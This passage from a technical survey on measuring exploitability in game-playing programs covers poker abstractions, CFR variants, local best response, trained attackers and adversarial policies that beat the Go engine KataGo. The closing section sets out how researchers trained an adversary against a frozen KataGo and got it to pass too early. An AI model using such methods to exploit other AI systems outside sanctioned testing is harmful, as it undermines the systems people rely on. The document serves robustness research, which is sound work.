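| Jack and queen merged | Full game | 69 |
| All three ranks distinct | Full game | 55 |

In the abstracted games, a player could tell only whether the public card matched its own. Letting both players distinguish jacks from queens raised the exploitability of the first player's strategy from 272 to 360. Giving the first player the full game while the second still had an abstraction raised it further, to 491. Exploitability also rose when the betting abstraction was made finer in a no-limit version of the game, from 238 when both players could only go all-in to 373 when both could also bet the size of the pot.

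Part of an example from the same paper shows how this can happen. The first player chooses A or B, and the second chooses c or d. A earns the first player 8 against c and 0 against d, while B earns 5 against c and 6 against d. In equilibrium, the first player plays B eight times in nine and secures an average of 5⅓. Suppose an abstraction gives the first player only B and the second only c. The solution is to play B, which earns at least 5 in the full game, so its exploitability is ⅓. If we add A to the abstraction, the solution switches to A, which takes advantage of the opponent's restriction to c. In the full game, the opponent can play d and hold A to 0, so the exploitability rises to 5⅓.

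Waugh and colleagues proved that a more detailed abstraction never makes the solved strategy more exploitable if the opponent plays the full game, as in the last two rows of the table. Solving then finds the least exploitable strategy the abstraction allows, and more detail only adds strategies to choose from.

Johanson and colleagues looked for the same problem in limit hold'em and found little sign of it. For each of four kinds of abstraction, larger versions gave less exploitable strategies. But they found another problem when they ran CFR for longer. Its strategy became less exploitable in the abstract game, as the theory guarantees, while its exploitability in the real game fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. They compare this to overfitting in machine learning, where a model keeps improving on its training data but gets worse on new data.

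Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012), in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, give figures for two abstractions of equal size. In one, exploitability in the real game fell to 277 mb/g within the first hour and then climbed to 305. In the other, it fell to 241 and climbed to 289. Without the exact calculation, the researchers would have seen only the steady progress in the abstract game. (Errors in a learned preference model can cause a similar problem for language models.)

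The developers of Polaris, the University of Alberta program that narrowly beat human professionals in 2008, made some of its strategies more aggressive by solving games with slightly altered payoffs. One strategy, called Orange, came from a game that paid 7% extra for every win. In the real game, Orange was exploitable for 227 mb/g, compared with 235 for the strategy trained on the true payoffs. The developers had expected such strategies to be more exploitable in return for winning more from weak opponents. In a follow-up test with another abstraction, exploitability was 267 mb/g with the true payoffs and 261 with a 4% bonus. Johanson and colleagues suggest that the altered payoffs may hide some of the errors that abstraction introduces. The improvement is small, but it shows that an equilibrium of the abstract game need not be the least exploitable strategy that the abstraction allows.

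### Training against a best response

To find that least exploitable strategy, Johanson and colleagues developed CFR-BR, which builds on the one safe case that Waugh and colleagues had identified. One player uses an abstraction and learns by CFR, while the other has the full game. Training the second player with CFR as well would have required about 140 terabytes of memory for that player, so the second player instead plays a best response to the first player's current strategy. A best responder never has positive regret, so the guarantee for CFR still holds.

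Computing a complete best response in every round would take 76 CPU-days each time. In the version the researchers recommend, the program draws a random flop and turn card, computes a best response only for the rest of the game, and then discards it. The second player learns by CFR without abstraction for the first two betting rounds. This reduces the second player's memory to about one gigabyte.

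Compared with ordinary CFR, CFR-BR reduced exploitability from 305 to 93 mb/g in the first of the two abstractions above, from 289 to 61 in the second, and from 104 to 41 in the much larger abstraction behind the 2011 version of Hyperborean. Much of the earlier weakness had therefore come from how researchers solved their abstractions rather than from the abstractions themselves. Even a strategy with only two buckets per round, small enough to fit on a floppy disk, was exploitable for 218 mb/g, which made it less exploitable than five of the seven programs in the 2010 table.

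These safer strategies did worse in matches. Against ordinary CFR strategies from the same abstractions, they lost by roughly 17 to 26 mb/g. They also lost more to the 2011 Hyperborean than the ordinary strategies did. CFR-BR optimizes a strategy against an opponent that knows the whole strategy and uses no abstraction, unlike the opponents in these matches.

The Alberta group hoped that CFR-BR might eventually bring exploitability below 1 mb/g. In 2012, they ran it on an abstraction that kept every meaningful distinction until the last betting round, using about two terabytes of memory. The resulting strategy's exploitability was 26.6 mb/g. According to Johanson, this convinced them that no abstraction of a size they could handle would get them to 1 mb/g.

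### Cepheus

Bowling and colleagues then solved the game without any abstraction, merging only hands that differ in nothing but the names of the suits. This left 1.38 × 10¹³ decision points. Johanson, who ran the computation, includes their account of it in his thesis. Their program, Cepheus, used a variant of CFR called CFR+, which differs from the usual versions in three ways:

- Most CFR programs update a random sample of the game in each round, while CFR+ updates all of it.
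- CFR+ never lets a regret total fall below zero. In ordinary CFR, an action that has built up a total of −1,000 must earn all of that back before the program tries it again. In CFR+, one good round is enough.
- The researchers used the final strategy instead of the average over all rounds. They had no proof that it would converge, but the best-response calculation showed it to be less exploitable than the average.

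The strategy and the regret totals would have filled 262 terabytes. The researchers compressed them to less than 11 terabytes and spread them over the disks of 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. They stopped after 1,579 rounds, which took 68.5 days, or 900 core-years. The accelerated best-response calculation gave an exploitability of 0.986 mb/g.

Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially solved" because a human lifetime is too short to tell Cepheus from a perfect player. They imagine someone who plays the best response to Cepheus without a mistake, at 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. That makes about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over a lifetime has a standard error of 5/√61,320,000 big blinds, or about 0.64 mb/g. To be 95% confident of finishing ahead, the player would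 need a true advantage of 1.64 times that, or 1.05 mb/g. Cepheus loses slightly less than that per hand to a best response, so even this player would have about a 6% chance of being behind after 70 years.

The threshold depends on how fast people play. A computer playing a million hands a second would finish a human lifetime's worth in about a minute, and with enough hands it could detect even a tiny weakness. Cepheus is not an exact equilibrium, but its remaining weakness is too small to matter to any human opponent.

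### Exact benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

No-limit hold'em is far too large for exact best-response calculation, so researchers rely on lower bounds on exploitability from methods such as local best response. They now use exact calculation mostly to test learning algorithms on smaller games.

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual tests had misled researchers. Many papers reported exploitability only in toy games such as Leduc hold'em, where a program does well by learning nearly exact probabilities for a few recurring situations. In large games, a program has to play sensibly in situations it has never seen. For those games, papers mostly reported the results of matches between programs. Each paper chose its own opponents, and the results can form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

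The researchers released exact calculations for five games with millions of decision points each. The calculation takes less than two minutes on an ordinary computer. One game is a version of liar's dice, and the other four are versions of noughts and crosses and 3×3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves.

Rudolph and colleagues used these games to compare general-purpose policy gradient methods, which shift a policy in small steps towards actions that have brought higher rewards, with specialised algorithms built on ideas such as CFR or repeated best responses. Over 7,000 training runs, the specialised algorithms did not outperform the general ones. Researchers had developed the specialised algorithms because many believed that policy gradient methods do not work in games with hidden information. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier studies had tuned the general methods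 poorly, partly because match results are a confusing guide to tuning.

*Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) adds games that are longer and harder to explore, but whose exploitability is still quick to calculate. Its method starts training games from positions in existing data instead of always from the beginning. With the same amount of computing, this allowed training to reach low exploitability in harder games. It could also bias the learned equilibrium, and the paper offers a partial remedy. The bias probably arises because the right play depends on how probable each hidden card is, and starting in the middle of a game can distort those probabilities.

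In September 2026, Li, Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind used exact exploitability to test programs that a language model had written. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, the model repeatedly edited the code of a search program, which simulates possible continuations before each move. The system kept the edits that improved results across 50 games. The best search methods ranked at or near the top of tournaments covering more than 400 games. Exploitability had not been used to choose these methods, so it served as an independent check.

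A search program has no written-out strategy to analyse, so the researchers ran each search 20 times at every decision point of three small games, averaged the results into a fixed strategy, and calculated exact best responses to it. The table shows the results with 1,000 simulations per move, in each game's own units.

| Program | Kuhn poker | Leduc hold'em | Liar's dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.458 | 2.374 | 0.781 |
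| Standard search | 0.170 | 1.517 | 0.570 |
| Evolved search | 0.124 | 0.952 | 0.566 |
| Evolved search, with evolved move and position estimates | 0.151 | 0.907 | 0.475 |
| The same, with evolved guesses about hidden information | 0.129 | 1.207 | 0.570 |
| CFR, 100 rounds | 0.008 | 0.096 | 0.022 |

The evolved search was less exploitable than the standard one in all three games, although the difference in liar's dice was within the margin of error. In Leduc hold'em, it was less exploitable with 100 simulations per move than the standard search was with 1,000. But every search program was more than nine times as exploitable in every case as the strategy CFR produced after 100 rounds. Programs that lead a large and varied tournament can therefore still have serious weaknesses in a six-card poker game.

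The second-to-last row concerns how a program guesses the opponent's hidden cards or dice, which it must do before each simulation. The evolved version infers them from the opponent's earlier actions, which should help against an opponent whose bets reflect its cards. Li and colleagues argue that this also makes the program easier to deceive, since a best responder can bet to suggest the wrong hand. The evidence is mixed. With the evolved guesses added, exploitability rose in Leduc hold'em (from 0.91 ± 0.06 to 1.21 ± 0.17, where ± is one standard error) and in liar's dice, but it varied widely between runs, and in Kuhn poker it fell.

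## Lower bounds in games too large to solve

No-limit hold'em and Go are far too large for the exact calculation that works in limit hold'em. Researchers instead measure how much some particular opponent wins against a policy. A best response wins at least as much as any other opponent, so the policy must be at least that exploitable. For any legal strategies q₁ and q₂ in the first and second seats:

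ε(π) ≥ [u₂(π₁, q₂) + u₁(q₁, π₂)] / 2

Like a best responder, the attacker may know the policy's probabilities in every situation but cannot see the other player's cards. If researchers design the attacker badly, the bound is weaker but still true.

The three-answer preference game from the first section shows how weak a lower bound can be. "Always A" loses to C 80% of the time, so its exploitability is 0.3. An attacker that always answers B wins only 30% of the time and gives a bound of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which is useless because exploitability is never negative. An attacker that picks answers at random wins about 53% of the time and gives a bound of 0.03. Only an attacker that always answers C reaches the full 0.3, and someone who had seen only the other two results could not tell how far those bounds were below the true value.

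Poker winnings also depend on luck, so a careful bound is the attacker's average winnings minus the margin of error.

### Local best response

Until 2016, developers of no-limit poker programs had little besides match results to judge them by. Lisý and Bowling (2016) then introduced a simple attacker called local best response (LBR) in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*. LBR plays ordinary hands against a program and looks up the program's action probabilities during play.

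LBR tracks the probability that the opponent holds each of the 1,326 possible private hands. At the start, every hand that contains none of LBR's own cards is equally likely. Each time the opponent acts, LBR applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each hand's probability by the probability that the opponent would take that action with that hand, then rescaling the results to add up to one.

Suppose all five public cards are on the table, the pot holds 10 big blinds, and LBR has a middling hand. The opponent is equally likely to have a strong hand that beats LBR's or a weak hand that loses to it. Its strategy is to check (decline to bet) 20% of the time with the strong hand and 80% of the time with the weak one. After the opponent checks, the strong hand has weight 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the weak hand has weight 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Rescaled to sum to 1, these give probabilities of 20% and 80%.

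LBR next estimates what each of its own actions is worth, compared with zero for folding. It looks only one action ahead and assumes that nobody bets again afterwards:

- If LBR checks, it wins the pot 80% of the time, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 big blinds.
- Suppose the opponent would fold half its weak hands, and none of its strong ones, to a bet of 10. The opponent then folds 40% of the time. LBR beats two thirds of the hands that remain, so the bet is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (2/3 × 20 − 1/3 × 10) = 10.
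- Suppose the opponent would fold every weak hand to an all-in bet of 90. LBR would then win the pot 80% of the time and lose 90 the rest of the time, for an average of −10.

LBR therefore bets 10. In general, if the pot is P, the cost of calling is c, the opponent folds with probability f, and LBR wins with probability w when the opponent does not fold, then a raise of b is worth:

f × P + (1 − f) × [w × (P + b) − (1 − w) × (c + b)]

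Earlier in a hand, LBR finds w by dealing out every possible combination of the remaining public cards.

The assumption that nobody bets again is usually false, and it can lead LBR to choose poor actions. The bound is still valid, because the winnings come from real hands played against the program's actual strategy.

LBR needs more computation than an ordinary match because, for every bet size it considers, it looks up how the opponent would respond with each of the 1,326 possible hands. Some programs work out their strategy during play, for all their possible hands at once. Testing such a program with n bet sizes takes only about n + 1 times as long as an ordinary match.

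### How the leading poker programs did

Lisý and Bowling first tried local best response (LBR) on a player that always calls. The best response to this player is to wait until all the cards are out and then go all-in with any hand more likely to win than lose. The best responder holds such a hand half the time and wins three quarters of those bets. With 200 big blinds at stake, it gains an average of 1/2 × (3/4 − 1/4) × 200 = 50 big blinds a hand.

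LBR won only 34. It went all-in as soon as its chance of winning passed one half, even if later cards could turn a good hand into a bad one. When the researchers made it check and call through the first two betting rounds, it won 49.

They then tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. The table gives LBR's winnings in mb/g.

| Bets LBR could make | Rounds in which LBR chose its action | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
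|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fold or call only) | All four | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| 56 sizes | All four | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| Pot-sized or all-in | Last two | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| 56 sizes | Last two | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

Slumbot and Act1 had finished second and third in the 2016 competition, where fewer than 24 mb/g decided every match among the top three. LBR won at least 3,302 mb/g from each of the four programs in its best setting. Allowing for a margin of error of 122, Lisý and Bowling concluded with 97.5% confidence that each was exploitable for more than 3,180. A player who folds every hand loses 750. (They did not test the 2016 winner, Baby Tartanian8, because its developers could not take part in time.)

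Most of this weakness came from how the programs merged similar hands into buckets. In one test, LBR used only bet sizes that the Hyperborean programs included in their abstractions, so neither program faced an unfamiliar bet. LBR still won 4,743 mb/g from the 2013 version and 4,789 mb/g from the 2014 version.

LBR's winnings depend heavily on its settings. With 56 bet sizes in every round, it won 574 mb/g from the 2014 Hyperborean, compared with 4,675 when it could bet only in the last two rounds. Large early bets either made the opponent fold while the pot was small or committed LBR's chips before it had learned much about the opponent's hand.

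Changing LBR's settings can even change which program appears more exploitable. *Supplementary Materials for DeepStack*, which accompanies the 2017 paper on that program, describes Act1 as about 1,300 mb/g less exploitable than Slumbot by LBR, although the two were within 20 mb/g of each other in play. But with 56 bet sizes in all four rounds, LBR won over three times as much from Act1 as from Slumbot. Two lower bounds cannot establish which program is more exploitable, because the attacker may have come closer to a best response against one than against the other.

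### What a low result means

Lisý and Bowling also tested Full Cards, a program whose exploitability they partly knew. It merged no hands, but to keep the calculation manageable, its abstraction allowed only folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and going all-in. It also played with 100 big blinds instead of 200. In the game restricted to those actions, an exact best response wins 90 mb/g against it, but LBR lost 536 mb/g using the same actions.

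A program can therefore have a weakness even when LBR's result is negative, including in the part of the game that LBR was exploring. Full Cards also had a much larger weakness elsewhere. When an opponent bet an amount outside the abstraction, the program treated it as one of the amounts in the abstraction. With 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, LBR won 2,403 mb/g from it. LBR still won 1,849 mb/g with only seven actions: folding, calling, the minimum bet, bets of two, four and eight times the pot, and going all-in.

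DeepStack is designed to avoid both merged hands and misread bets. It solves a small part of the game afresh at each decision, starting from the actual cards and bets, instead of storing a strategy for the whole game. A neural network estimates the value of positions beyond this part. The table gives LBR's results against DeepStack and Full Cards in mb/g.

| What LBR could do | Full Cards | DeepStack |
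|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | −424 ± 37 | −428 ± 87 |
| Bet the pot or go all-in, in the last two rounds | −536 ± 87 | −383 ± 219 |
| Choose from 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds | 2,403 ± 87 | −775 ± 255 |
| Choose from 56 bet sizes on the flop, then fold or call | 1,008 ± 68 | −602 ± 214 |

The first two rows are weak evidence for DeepStack, since LBR loses about as much to Full Cards, which it can beat heavily in other settings. The last two are more informative because LBR failed to beat DeepStack even with the unusual bet sizes that were enough to beat Full Cards. The setting in the final row targets the flop, where DeepStack relies most on its neural networks.

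Moravčík and colleagues report DeepStack's LBR bound as 0, noting that LBR found no positive bound. They suggest that DeepStack may be much less exploitable than earlier programs, or that finding its weaknesses may take an attacker that looks further ahead. Their results cannot distinguish between these explanations. DeepStack also played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won an average of 492 mb/g. After an adjustment for luck, all 11 players who completed 3,000 hands lost, the best of them by 70 mb/g. These matches give no positive bound either, and the human players could not consult DeepStack's probabilities.

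For a different program from 2020, Timbers and colleagues cite LBR results that range from a loss of 867 mb/g to a win of 46. Only the bet sizes changed between these results, but a team that stopped after the first setting would have found no weakness. When several attackers give different results, the highest is the best lower bound, which here is 46 mb/g before any margin of error.

### Training an attacker

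LBR's rule of thumb about future betting makes sense only in poker. Timbers and colleagues wanted a method for any two-player zero-sum game in which a computer can list what the opponent might be hiding, so they trained a separate attacker against each target.

The method keeps the target policy fixed, which makes the target part of the attacker's environment, like the deck of cards. The best possible policy in that environment is a best response to the target. Standard reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, can therefore search for it.

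The attacker, ISMCTS-BR, combines a neural network with a tree search like the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). Before each move, it runs many simulations:

1. It draws the opponent's hidden cards at random, using the exact probabilities that follow from the target's policy and the play so far.
2. It plays forward from there. The target's moves come from the target's own policy, while the attacker favours moves that have done well in earlier simulations or that the network recommends.
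3. When it reaches a new situation, the network estimates the result, and the search uses that estimate to update the moves that led there.

The attacker then chooses its move according to how often the simulations tried each one. During training, the network learns to predict game results and the moves the search tries most, which improves later searches. A typical experiment used about 128 of Google's TPU machine-learning chips to play games and another four to train the network.

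The search works best with the target's exact probabilities, but it can use an imitation of the target if the target is slow or its developers will not reveal the probabilities. A poor imitation weakens the attacker, but the bound remains valid as long as the researchers measure the attacker's winnings against the real target.

Timbers and colleagues checked the method on targets with known exploitability. Against random play, the attacker won 98% of what an exact best response would win in Leduc hold'em, the six-card toy game from the previous section, and 90% in limit hold'em. They also tested it against near-equilibrium strategies from ten rounds of CFR+, the algorithm behind the limit hold'em program Cepheus. There the attacker won between 94.9% and 99.9% of the best response's winnings in small versions of Goofspiel, a bidding game, and Scotland Yard, a board game about hunting a hidden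 fugitive.

The next table compares the trained attacker with LBR in limit hold'em. The figures are average winnings over the two seats, in mb/g.

| Target | Trained attacker | LBR | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| Always calls | 1,135 | 1,155 | 1,165 |
| Plays at random | 3,980 | 2,845 | 4,400 |

LBR does slightly better against a player who always calls, because its assumption that opponents check and call to the end is then correct. Against random play the assumption is wrong, and LBR finds less than two thirds of the exploitability. In no-limit hold'em, a best response wins roughly 50 big blinds a hand from a player who always calls, and both attackers came close to that. Against a player who calls half the time and otherwise raises at random, the trained attacker won 47.9 big blinds a hand and LBR won 24.4.

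These tests show that the attacker can find nearly all of the exploitability when the target or the game is simple, but they are poor evidence that it can do so against a strong program in a large game. Timbers and colleagues trained the attacker against a reconstruction of the 2016 version of Slumbot, made with help from Slumbot's developer. The attacker won 1,259 mb/g, which was more than the 763 LBR had won when free to bet in every round, but far less than the 4,020 LBR had won when it only checked and called in the first two rounds.

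The trained attacker used the same four actions (fold, call, bet the pot and go all-in) that LBR had used to win 4,020, and it was free to wait as LBR did. If the reconstruction was accurate, the trained attacker missed at least two thirds of the exploitability. Timbers and colleagues see making LBR wait as hand-tuning for poker, and point out that their method needed none. That is an advantage in games where nobody knows what to tune, but for Slumbot the hand-tuned attacker gives the better bound.

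### Go and the cost of an attack

The same method works in Go, which has no hidden cards. Timbers and colleagues attacked two programs, TD25 and MSE, that they had trained with the AlphaZero method. TD25 learned to estimate who was winning by using estimates from 25 moves later in the game, while MSE used final results. TD25 won about 77% of the games between them.

The attacker won roughly 40% of its games against TD25 and 20% against MSE. Timbers and colleagues conclude that MSE is less exploitable, although it is the weaker player. But an attacker that wins less than half its games, averaged over both colours, gives no positive lower bound on exploitability. The lower win rate against MSE could equally mean that this attacker had more trouble learning to beat it.

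A change in training supports the view that the earlier results mainly measured the attacker's limits. The programs under attack ran 800 search simulations before each move. The researchers started a new attacker against a target that ran only one, then raised the number in steps to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. The attacker's win rate rose to around 90%, so the target's exploitability was at least 0.4 out of a possible 0.5.

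Developers would learn little about a Go program even from a perfect measurement of its exploitability. Go has no luck and usually no ties, so with perfect play one colour always wins. If a program always makes the same move in the same position, its exploitability, averaged over the two colours, must be either 0 or 1/2. When it has the losing colour, a best response beats it, but the program gives up no win that it could have guaranteed. When it has the winning colour, either it never makes a losing mistake, or the best responder finds one winning sequence and repeats it in every game. In practice, every program that anyone can beat when it has the winning colour scores 1/2, the worst possible value. A program that randomises its moves can score between 0 and 1/2, but only to the extent that the randomness makes it avoid its mistakes some of the time.

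Chess has the same problem, with draws as a third possible result. In poker, the luck of the deal and the hidden cards limit what even a perfect opponent can win, so exploitability ranges from under 1 mb/g to tens of thousands.

Timbers and colleagues therefore also look at how much training the attacker needs. They illustrate this with two Leduc hold'em strategies of almost equal exploitability. One always folds and is exploitable for exactly 1 in the game's own units. The other comes from seven rounds of CFR+ and is exploitable for 1.01. The attacker learned to exploit the folding strategy much sooner.

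The amount of training an attack needs is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on the attacker's algorithm and the information it starts with. The attackers in Go did far better after training on easier versions of their target. If one method needs a lot of training to find a weakness, another may find it with less. People can also learn to exploit a weakness once an attacker has found it, as they did with KataGo.

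### Card games and fighting games

Training an attacker against a fixed target is now a common test in games too large for exact calculation. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), the target is Solly, a program that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game about the digits on banknotes. The test used a separate attacker for each seat in a small three-player version, in case Solly was easier to exploit from some seats than from others. The attackers won about 1.0 per round on average against a copy of Solly from early in its training.

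Two evenly matched programs can fare differently against an opponent that tries to exploit them. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, showed this in Legends of Code and Magic, a collectible card game in which players build decks and then fight with the cards they draw. The champion program, ByteRL, chooses its moves with a neural network alone. Rubin built a rival that also searches ahead.

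Such a search is hard to do properly in this card game because a battle starts with about 2¹⁰¹ hidden possibilities. Poker programs such as DeepStack and ReBeL can keep a probability for every hand the opponent might hold because there are only 1,326. Rubin's program instead samples a few dozen possible sets of hidden cards, evaluates its plans for the turn as though each sample were face up, and picks the plan with the best average result. This shortcut is not guaranteed to approach an equilibrium, so Rubin suspected that it might make the program easier to exploit.

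Rubin repeated an attack on ByteRL that other researchers had published in 2024, then used the same procedure on two versions of the new program. Each attacker trained for 250 rounds against a frozen target on a fixed set of 32 decks.

| Target | Win rate against ByteRL | Attacker's final win rate | Attacker's highest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteRL | about 50% | 90.1% | 97.0% |
| Search with 16 samples | 50.5% | 61.9% | 65.0% |
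| Search with 64 samples | 56.6% | 69.3% | 74.5% |

The first search version was even with ByteRL in head-to-head play, but an attacker's win rate against it was 28 percentage points lower than against ByteRL. The attack on ByteRL passed a 90% win rate within 50 rounds. These results imply exploitability of at least 0.40 for ByteRL, 0.12 for the first search version and 0.19 for the second.

The comparison is looser than the table suggests. The match results and the attacks used different settings. During the attacks the search programs knew which cards were in the opponent's deck, and in the matches they had to guess. Both match results also came from 64 samples, including the one in the 16-sample row. Rubin ran only one attack per target, so the difference between the two search versions could be due to chance. The attack procedure, which other researchers had developed for ByteRL, may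 also work better against ByteRL than against other programs. Rubin has therefore shown that this attack works less well against the search programs, but not that they are less exploitable. Rubin did not attack the version that won 51.35% of 10,000 games against ByteRL under competition time limits.

Results from fighting games are more discouraging. Players move, block and strike in real time, and each kind of attack has a counter, much as in rock-paper-scissors. Ding's Princeton dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), compares five ways of training policies for Street Fighter II. For each method and each side of the screen, Ding froze the highest-rated policy and trained an attacker on the other side with PPO, a common policy gradient method.

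| What each policy trained against | Best Elo rating (left / right) | Attacker's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's current version | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| The same, with one side learning more slowly | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| All earlier versions, equally often | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| An equilibrium mixture of earlier versions | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| A league that includes dedicated exploiters | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

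The ratings on the left side differ by about 600 points, but the attackers beat every policy at least 88% of the time. They also won 99% of the time against a policy that had trained only against the game's built-in opponents. Ding takes this as a sign that training against other learners makes policies more robust. The improvement is small, and with margins of up to five points, much of it could be noise. People could also beat the policies fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and landing well-timed low kicks.

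In *FootsiesGym*, McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026) used Footsies, a much simpler fighting game in which one special attack ends the round. They compared two versions of PPO with two other methods, PFSP and EMAgnet. PFSP saves past versions of a policy and trains the current version mostly against those that still beat it. EMAgnet pulls a policy towards a running average of its past settings. They trained five policies with each method and three attackers against each policy.

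Policies of all four kinds rarely beat their attackers. EMAgnet did better than both versions of PPO in direct play, but its attackers won the most. McDonald and colleagues present this as a gap between performance in direct play and under attack that win rates alone would not reveal. Their statistics only partly support this, because EMAgnet did significantly worse under attack than PFSP but not significantly worse than either version of PPO. They also tuned all the methods only lightly.

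The attackers may have missed some of the policies' weaknesses. One version of the special attack requires holding the attack button for 15 consecutive decisions, then releasing it while moving forward or back. A player choosing actions at random has about a 0.001% chance of doing this from any given moment. The policies almost never learned the move, apart from one version of PPO that used it briefly and then stopped. The attackers trained with the same settings as that version, so they could easily have missed that a policy had no defence against the move.

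## Adversaries that beat superhuman Go engines

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs specifically to beat the Go engine KataGo. One of these programs won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, even though beginners can beat the program. The researchers' method resembles the learned best response that Timbers and colleagues developed at about the same time. Because anyone can download KataGo, other people could check the results, and some learned to beat it the same way.

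### How KataGo learns

David Wu described KataGo in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), and volunteers have since continued its training on their own computers. KataGo's neural network has two main outputs. The policy gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value estimates the chance of winning from the current position.

Before each move, KataGo also searches ahead. It builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, and each added position counts as one visit. To decide which continuation to explore next, the search picks the move with the highest score:

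V + α × p × √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

V is the average value of the positions already examined after that move, and p is the probability the policy gives it. N and n are the numbers of positions examined so far from the current position and from that move, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have led to good positions, and the second favours moves that are likely under the policy but rarely tried so far. On the opponent's turns in the tree, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side, so it models the opponent as also looking for the best move.

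KataGo learns by playing against itself. After each game, training adjusts the policy to match the moves the search preferred, and the value estimate to match the actual winner. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better examples to learn from. To save time, early training ran a full search on only a quarter of the turns and trained the policy only on those.

The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 57 million games. They estimate that training took at least 15,881 GPU-days, measured on Nvidia V100 chips. Without search, this version plays about as well as a top-100 European player. They estimate that with 128 visits per move it is stronger than any human, and that with 512 it is more than 600 Elo points above the top-ranked human.

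Researchers had good reasons to expect self-play to remove weaknesses. If one copy of KataGo finds a way to beat the other, training reinforces that strategy, and the losing side then has to learn a defence. Wang and colleagues expected self-play to have already found most of the easy exploits. In theory, some idealised forms of self-play also converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit.

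KataGo's training differs from those idealised forms, though. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that learns only to beat its latest copy cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Even without such cycling, KataGo learns only about positions that arise when it plays itself, so it never learns how to play the kinds of position that both copies avoid.

Researchers disagreed about how surprising a successful attack would be. *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes a critic who said it was textbook material that simple self-play fails to remove exploits. The researchers replied that most machine-learning experts they had asked beforehand expected the attack to fail.

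### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, a procedure they call victim-play. The adversary learned only from its own turns, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. On the board it could only place stones or pass, but it could also submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, as anyone with a copy of the program can.

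The adversary used this access in its search to sample KataGo's moves from KataGo's policy. It chose its own moves in the tree by the rule above.

Suppose only one reply avoids the adversary's trap, and KataGo's policy gives that reply a probability of 2%. An ordinary search assumes a capable opponent, so it soon concentrates on the good reply and rates the trap as a mistake. The adversary's search tries the good reply in only about 2% of its simulations, so it rates the trap highly. This makes the adversary good at beating KataGo, but its ratings can be badly wrong against other opponents.

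This model of KataGo is exact when KataGo plays without search, but it underestimates KataGo's strength when KataGo does search. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs a complete KataGo search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree. If KataGo uses 4,096 visits, the adversary's search takes about 4,096 times as much compute, so they used this version only for a few tests.

The adversary started with a random network, which would almost always lose to a strong version of KataGo, so the researchers trained it against gradually stronger opponents. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) compares this to the way people learn. The adversary first played an old version of KataGo without search. Once it won more than half its games, it moved on to a later version. After it could beat the newest version, the researchers let KataGo search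 and raised the number of visits in steps.

Training a better Go player would be an uninteresting way to beat KataGo, so Wang and colleagues looked for an adversary that beat KataGo with little computation and lost to players whom KataGo beats. The adversary's network was much smaller than KataGo's and needed nearly 50 times less computation to evaluate a position.

### Winning by passing

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search, or 99.9%. Its training took 20.4 GPU-days, about 0.13% of KataGo's.

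The adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. It secured one corner, let KataGo surround the rest of the board, and scattered weak stones inside KataGo's area. Then it passed. KataGo, apparently far ahead, passed too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules in use, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones. The adversary's corner counted, but most of KataGo's area did not, because KataGo had never captured the weak stones inside it.

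In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times and won the other three. After its last move before passing, it predicted a win by about 134 points on average, but it lost by an average of 86.

Many Go players objected that this was a technicality, because KataGo had won easily by the human convention of removing doomed stones before counting. In their view, the researchers had beaten KataGo under different rules from the ones it was playing by.

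The objection is partly wrong. KataGo receives the scoring rules as an input and trains under many rule sets. Wang and colleagues used the set most common in its training and turned off the optional features that make KataGo pass more readily for human opponents. The rules they used remove some doomed stones automatically, but only inside areas whose surrounding stones the opponent could never capture, even with unlimited moves in a row. KataGo's areas did not yet meet that condition. One Go player in the LessWrong discussion at first blamed the scoring system but withdrew the criticism after checking this point.

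KataGo's behavior with search also shows that it had the right rules available. With even a little search, it evaluates the position that would result if both sides passed, finds that it would lose, and plays on. The adversary won 15% of games against KataGo with eight visits. A more compute-intensive adversary search, which models KataGo's own search, raised that to 88%, but won only 8% against 16 visits. Another commenter therefore argued that the attack revealed little of practical importance, since the network is meant to suggest moves for the search and hardly anyone uses KataGo without search.

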